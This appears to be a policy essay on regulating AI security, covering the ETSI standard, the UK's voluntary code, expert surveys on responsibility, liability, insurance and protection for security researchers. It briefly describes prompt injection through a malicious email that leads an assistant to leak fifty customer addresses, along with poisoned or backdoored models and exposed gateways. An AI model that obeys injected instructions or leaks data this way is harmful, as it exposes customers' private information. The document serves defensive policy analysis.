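Mathematical proof might avoid some of the limits of testing, but someone first has to write a formal specification of what the software must do. *Response to CISA Request for Information on Secure by Design AI Software* (2024), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, proposes software that carries a proof that it meets such a specification, and hardware that runs only such software. A proof covers every input, so an attacker couldn't get around it by trying another wording. An engineer can specify that a program never sends one customer's record to another customer's address, but it is much harder to specify that a model never mistakes a stranger's text for an instruction.

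Proving security therefore looks more promising for the software around a model, as in CaMeL, than for the model itself. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. The study's example is a mechanism that stops an AI system from sending data out without permission.

A less ambitious approach is to require things an inspector can check. ETSI's standard, for example, requires developers to publish a policy for receiving vulnerability reports and to release cryptographic hashes of the model components they share. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, which recipients can use to confirm that nobody has altered the file. An inspector could check both requirements in minutes. But a hash can't show whether the developer unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data, because the file would still match.

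### Twenty-two months from evidence to standard

The UK's assessment draws on evidence collected up to February 2024, and ETSI adopted the standard based on it 22 months later. Products changed a lot in between. For example, nearly all the CVE records that Girnus and colleagues attributed to MCP servers date from 2025.

The standard is already out of date. None of its provisions mentions agents or their tools by name, and indirect prompt injection appears only in the introduction. The newest dated documents on its reference list are from 2024. It cites the 2023 edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks, although NIST had published a new edition earlier in 2025.

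The standard's general rules still cover agents better than this suggests. Its limit on an AI system's permissions applies to an agent's tools. Companies must also reassess the threats whenever they add or change a setting. This could apply when a connector gains new tools, as Dropbox's did. But the connector's maker chooses those tools, and the standard doesn't clearly require the maker to announce them, so the operator may not know it needs to reassess the threats.

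The UK government's May 2024 draft code came closer to solving this, because it would have made developers tell users about additional model functions and let them opt out. The final code covers updates instead, because respondents said that open-source developers would struggle to meet the original requirement, according to the *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

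Broad wording stays current for longer, but it is harder to enforce. The 2024 draft called for organisations to review their AI security training at least every six months, while the standard says "regularly". The draft also said that operators "shall" be able to restore a known good state, which the standard weakened to "should". Other requirements became stronger. The draft called for an incident management plan, and the standard adds that companies must test it and have a recovery plan.

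Lawmakers can put a broad duty in the law and leave the details to technical standards, which are easier to update. The EU did this for high-risk AI systems, but the standards were late, which helped delay the duty.

### Who should carry the duty?

After fifty addresses leaked, each company involved could blame another. The laboratory trained a model that can't reliably tell instructions from data. The software firm built an assistant whose login gives access to every customer record. The retailer approved that login and connected the assistant to a public inbox.

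*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries on who should deal with 24 risks from AI, including security vulnerabilities and attacks on AI systems. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's scores and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025. For each risk, experts who knew the subject scored seven groups from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Of the 272 experts, 103 said they had expertise in the security risk.

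Developers of general-purpose models and "governance actors" (governments, regulators and standards bodies) received median scores of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Users and other people affected by AI mostly received 2 or 3, although the experts considered them the most vulnerable.

The agreement is looser than the word "consensus" suggests. Scores counted as a consensus if at least 90% of them were within one point of the median. If the median was 4, the consensus could include both experts who thought a developer "moderately" responsible and experts who thought it "primarily" responsible. Participants also assigned much of the responsibility to frontier AI companies, but only nine of them, or 4% of those who gave their type of employer, worked for one.

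Some of the written comments disagree sharply with the scores. One expert called it "wrong-headed" to hold model developers responsible for security, because the vulnerability lies in the whole AI system and whoever deploys that system should manage it. Another blamed the design of the models, which process an administrator's text and a user's text in the same way, but still concluded that only external safeguards can help. On privacy, a third expert put the main responsibility on the operator, because it chooses the suppliers and decides how long to keep the logs.

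Saeri and colleagues describe the disagreement about responsibility as largely normative. People disagree about how much direct and remote causes should count and who in a supply chain should be liable, and more data won't settle those questions. Respondents in the study also gave a single score for responsibility, which didn't separate who could act from who should. In the retailer's case, the laboratory is best placed to make the model harder to fool, while the software firm and the retailer control the login.

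A rule can follow that division and give each company duties over the part it controls. ETSI's standard, for example, states which group each provision applies to. But so many organisations may then share the responsibility that nobody bears it, which Saeri and colleagues call an "accountability sink". Data protection law reduces this risk by making the retailer answer to its customers, whichever supplier was at fault. The retailer can then try to recover its costs from the supplier, if its contract allows.

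### Copies, small suppliers and foreign services

A regulator can fine the developer of an open-weight model, but neither can recall the copies that people have downloaded. ETSI's standard states that some of its provisions for developers are less applicable to open-source models. An anonymous user who fine-tunes a model and republishes it may be a developer under the standard's definition, but a regulator would have trouble finding that person.

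Small suppliers are easier to find but may be unable to afford compliance, although nobody has measured the burden on them. In the UK consultation, 62% of the 65 organisations that answered a question about costs said the proposed requirements would have financial or other effects on them. Some also expected trouble finding people with the right skills. DSIT believes that a successful attack costs more than good security, but too few respondents gave figures to test this.

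Foreign suppliers are a familiar problem in product safety. The UK's law on connected consumer devices, such as doorbells and baby monitors, puts duties on importers and distributors as well as manufacturers, so the regulator can usually act against a company in the UK. A hosted model can reach UK users without an importer or distributor. The nearest equivalent is the operator. Under ETSI's standard, operators are to assess outside providers before using them, and to justify in writing any decision to use a poorly documented model or component.

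This works only if operators know who their suppliers are. In Dragos's experiment, some prompts went to American companies that resold a Chinese laboratory's models, and others passed through systems that Dragos couldn't identify. The retailer could therefore assess its contracted supplier but know nothing about the company that processes its customers' emails.

### What companies have reason to hide

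The UK government considered asking AI developers to tell their customers what they had done to secure a product. It dropped the idea because of the burden on organisations and "potential liability concerns", and because it seemed less likely than a code of practice to improve security. The liability concern is understandable, because a customer could use an inaccurate statement against the developer in court. But the government was relying on customers to reward secure products, and its decision left them with less information to judge which products were secure.

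The same fear can discourage companies from reporting failures. Mandatory reporting covers only incidents that meet a legal threshold. If an employee notices the assistant's odd draft and deletes it before anything leaves the company, the retailer often has no duty to report it. A regulator would learn a lot from such near misses, including whether its rules were working. But the retailer's lawyers may see a written account of one mainly as evidence that a future claimant could use.

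Outside security researchers, not the suppliers, revealed EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and the thefts of prompts from inference providers. But a researcher who tests a live service may violate its terms of use or an anti-hacking law. These laws were mostly written for break-ins, and it is unclear how they apply to prompt injection. A researcher who emails instructions to a company's AI assistant doesn't need to guess a password to make it do something the company never allowed.

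At a workshop that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, held with Stanford in July 2022, most participants saw no need at that time to amend anti-hacking laws specifically for attacks on AI systems. They wanted US agencies to clarify how AI security fits into existing rules. The workshop predated ChatGPT, and its recommendation doesn't settle whether researchers have enough protection. Also in 2022, the US Department of Justice said it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law, but a company can still sue a researcher or close their account.

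### The case for relying on existing law

These problems matter less if AI doesn't need its own security rules. Dempsey (2021), in *Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that AI models are software and argues that their vulnerabilities are in key ways a subset of cybersecurity vulnerabilities. On this view, lawmakers should treat AI risks as extensions of other digital risks until someone shows they are different.

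Much of the evidence since then supports Dempsey. Shifat and colleagues found no new class of coding weakness in advisories about language-model software. The attackers who stole data through Drift and LiteLLM wanted passwords and access tokens, which security teams already know how to replace. Existing law also applies without anyone having to decide what counts as AI. The GDPR covers the leak of fifty addresses whether a model or an employee sent the email, and the Cyber Resilience Act's rule on secure default settings will cover many AI servers that currently need no password.

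A regulator can require good processes, such as narrow permissions, usable logs and a tested recovery plan, and penalise companies that lack them, without having to certify that a model is secure. For example, if an inspector had made the retailer limit its assistant to one customer's record per email, the malicious message might still have fooled the model, but the assistant couldn't have collected fifty addresses.

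The argument is weaker for the models themselves. Conventional flaws make up a high share of CVE records partly because of what the catalogue leaves out. Process rules also can't reveal a backdoor. A developer could keep excellent records, follow every procedure and still sell the retailer a poisoned refund model. Narrow permissions wouldn't help much, because the model's job is to decide on refunds.

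Existing security rules and advice also have a mixed record. Verizon found that organisations do not fully fix most of the flaws on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities. This is a reason not to expect too much of existing rules, but also to enforce them before writing new ones.

Dempsey also noted that many people may not realise a security policy applies to AI if it doesn't mention AI. Dempsey therefore recommended naming AI explicitly in existing policies, at least in the short run, without creating separate rules. CSET's workshop report makes similar recommendations, but Dempsey co-wrote it, so it is not independent support for this view.

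### Why the UK chose a voluntary code

The UK government gave several reasons in 2024 for starting with a voluntary code. It wanted international agreement on the basic requirements and more evidence before regulating. It expected flexible principles to adapt as the technology changed and to burden companies less. It also hoped developers would compete on security.

This kind of competition requires customers who ask about security. In the government's survey of 350 UK businesses that used AI or were considering it, 39% said they did not expect particular security features from AI companies, and 33% were unsure. A developer would struggle to win those customers by spending more on security.

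The consultation received 123 responses. Of the 116 that answered the main question, 80% supported the plan for a voluntary code followed by a global standard, and 11% opposed it. DSIT cited this support when it decided not to make the requirements mandatory. But respondents were judging the plan as a whole, not choosing between voluntary and binding rules. Some respondents wanted binding rules later. Among the opponents, some thought a new standard was unnecessary, while others wanted binding requirements immediately.

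It is hard to tell how many people wanted binding rules. Support for them was a "frequently cited" theme among the 28 respondents who explained why they disagreed with the government's analysis of the alternatives. DSIT used that label for any theme that at least 15% of respondents mentioned, which in this case could mean only five. The totals also give a trade association's response the same weight as an individual's. techUK's *Response to the Call for Views on the Cyber Security* (2024) says that most of the technology companies that contributed to it saw no need for a new national code, but it counts as one response.

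When DSIT asked whether the code was detailed enough to improve security, 45% said yes, 32% said no and 23% didn't know. DSIT overstated this result by calling the 45% a "majority", and gave the level of support as one reason for not adding more specific requirements. Instead, it commissioned a separate guide on how to follow the code.

The UK government's precedent for AI security rules is its work on connected devices. It published a voluntary code with 13 guidelines in 2018, but legal requirements covering three of them did not take effect until April 2024. Manufacturers can't give every device the same default password, must provide a way to report security flaws, and must say how long they will supply security updates. An inspector can check all three without trying to hack the device.

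AI has some equally simple problems, such as LiteLLM gateways that accept the sample administrator key. A short list of requirements to address these problems would be easier to enforce than a duty to withstand attacks. The device law shows that a voluntary code can lead to a law. The government presents that law as an achievement but gives no figures on whether devices became more secure.

In January 2025, the government repeated a promise to pass binding legislation on the "handful of companies" that develop the most powerful AI systems.

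### Who wants binding rules?

The Future of Life Institute wants much more. It asked CISA to support a system in which developers of advanced AI register large training runs and need a licence before they release potentially dangerous systems. To get one, they would have to pass an independent audit of safety, security and reliability. The institute also wants binding security standards that account for AI in critical infrastructure, and strict liability for developers, which would make them pay for certain harms even if they hadn't been careless.

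Saeri and colleagues also argue that voluntary action isn't enough. A developer that spends money protecting its weights bears the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to others, and a competitor that spends less can release its models sooner. They suggest correcting this with regulation, liability, mandatory insurance and transparency requirements. They base their case for these measures on economic reasoning, since they didn't ask the experts they surveyed which ones would work.

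The US administration opposes state AI laws, as President Trump's December 2025 executive order shows. The order doesn't settle whether narrower security requirements are justified.

### What each option would solve

| Option | What it helps with | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary code | Gives willing companies clear advice and customers terms to put in contracts | Careless companies can ignore it |
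| Mandatory baseline | Sets a minimum for careless companies, especially on points that are easy to inspect | A company that complies may still have a model that is easy to fool |
| Independent audits | Let outsiders check a company's claims | Results go out of date, and auditors lack agreed methods |
| Liability | Makes companies pay for harm to others | Victims need proof, and some suppliers can't pay or are abroad |
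| Insurance conditions | Can change each year when a policy is renewed | Insurers have little data on losses from AI incidents |
| Protected incident sharing | Reveals failures and near misses | Nobody has to fix the problem |
| Legal protection for researchers | Brings more flaws to light | Outsiders can't inspect private training data or internal systems |

Audits have support from people who disagree about regulation. CSET's participants wanted policymakers to go beyond writing standards and provide places to test AI systems, or make audits possible. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked developing audit protocols seventh in importance. Three of the researchers on that study work for a company that sells audits. Because the protocols still have to be developed, a law that required audits now would come before the methods for doing them are ready.

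Liability depends heavily on evidence. In an invented example, a developer could spend £300,000 a year on a safeguard that would prevent £1 million of harm to its customers' customers. The safeguard is clearly worth having. But suppose the victims can prove their case for only 20% of the harm. The developer then expects to pay £200,000 in compensation without the safeguard, so it saves £100,000 by leaving customers exposed. The safeguard pays for itself only if

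share of harm that victims can prove × total harm > cost of the safeguard

which here means a share above 30%. Strict liability would raise the share, because victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness. They would still have to show that the developer's system caused the loss, which is difficult when a malicious email, a confused model and a faulty update can produce the same reply. A requirement to keep good logs would therefore make liability more effective.

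Insurers could move faster than lawmakers. They could refuse to cover an AI assistant that can open every customer record, and add new conditions the following year. But they need a way to tell a secure company from an insecure one. Several insurers already use Black Kite's data, though its scans can flag flaws that an attacker couldn't use. A weakness in a popular model could also affect thousands of policyholders in the same week, which might lead insurers to exclude such losses.

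In Gekker and colleagues' study, incident sharing was one of the few projects to rank high for both importance (second) and cost-effectiveness (sixth). In US aviation, for example, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and other workers since 1976, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if people report them promptly. AI reports would need more careful handling, because a description of a working prompt injection could help other attackers, and suppliers may have no complete fix to release before a report is shared.

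A law to protect researchers could set similar conditions. It might cover people who test with their own accounts and data, avoid disrupting the service, and give the supplier time to respond before they publish. The supplier could still be slow to act, as xAI was with Grok.
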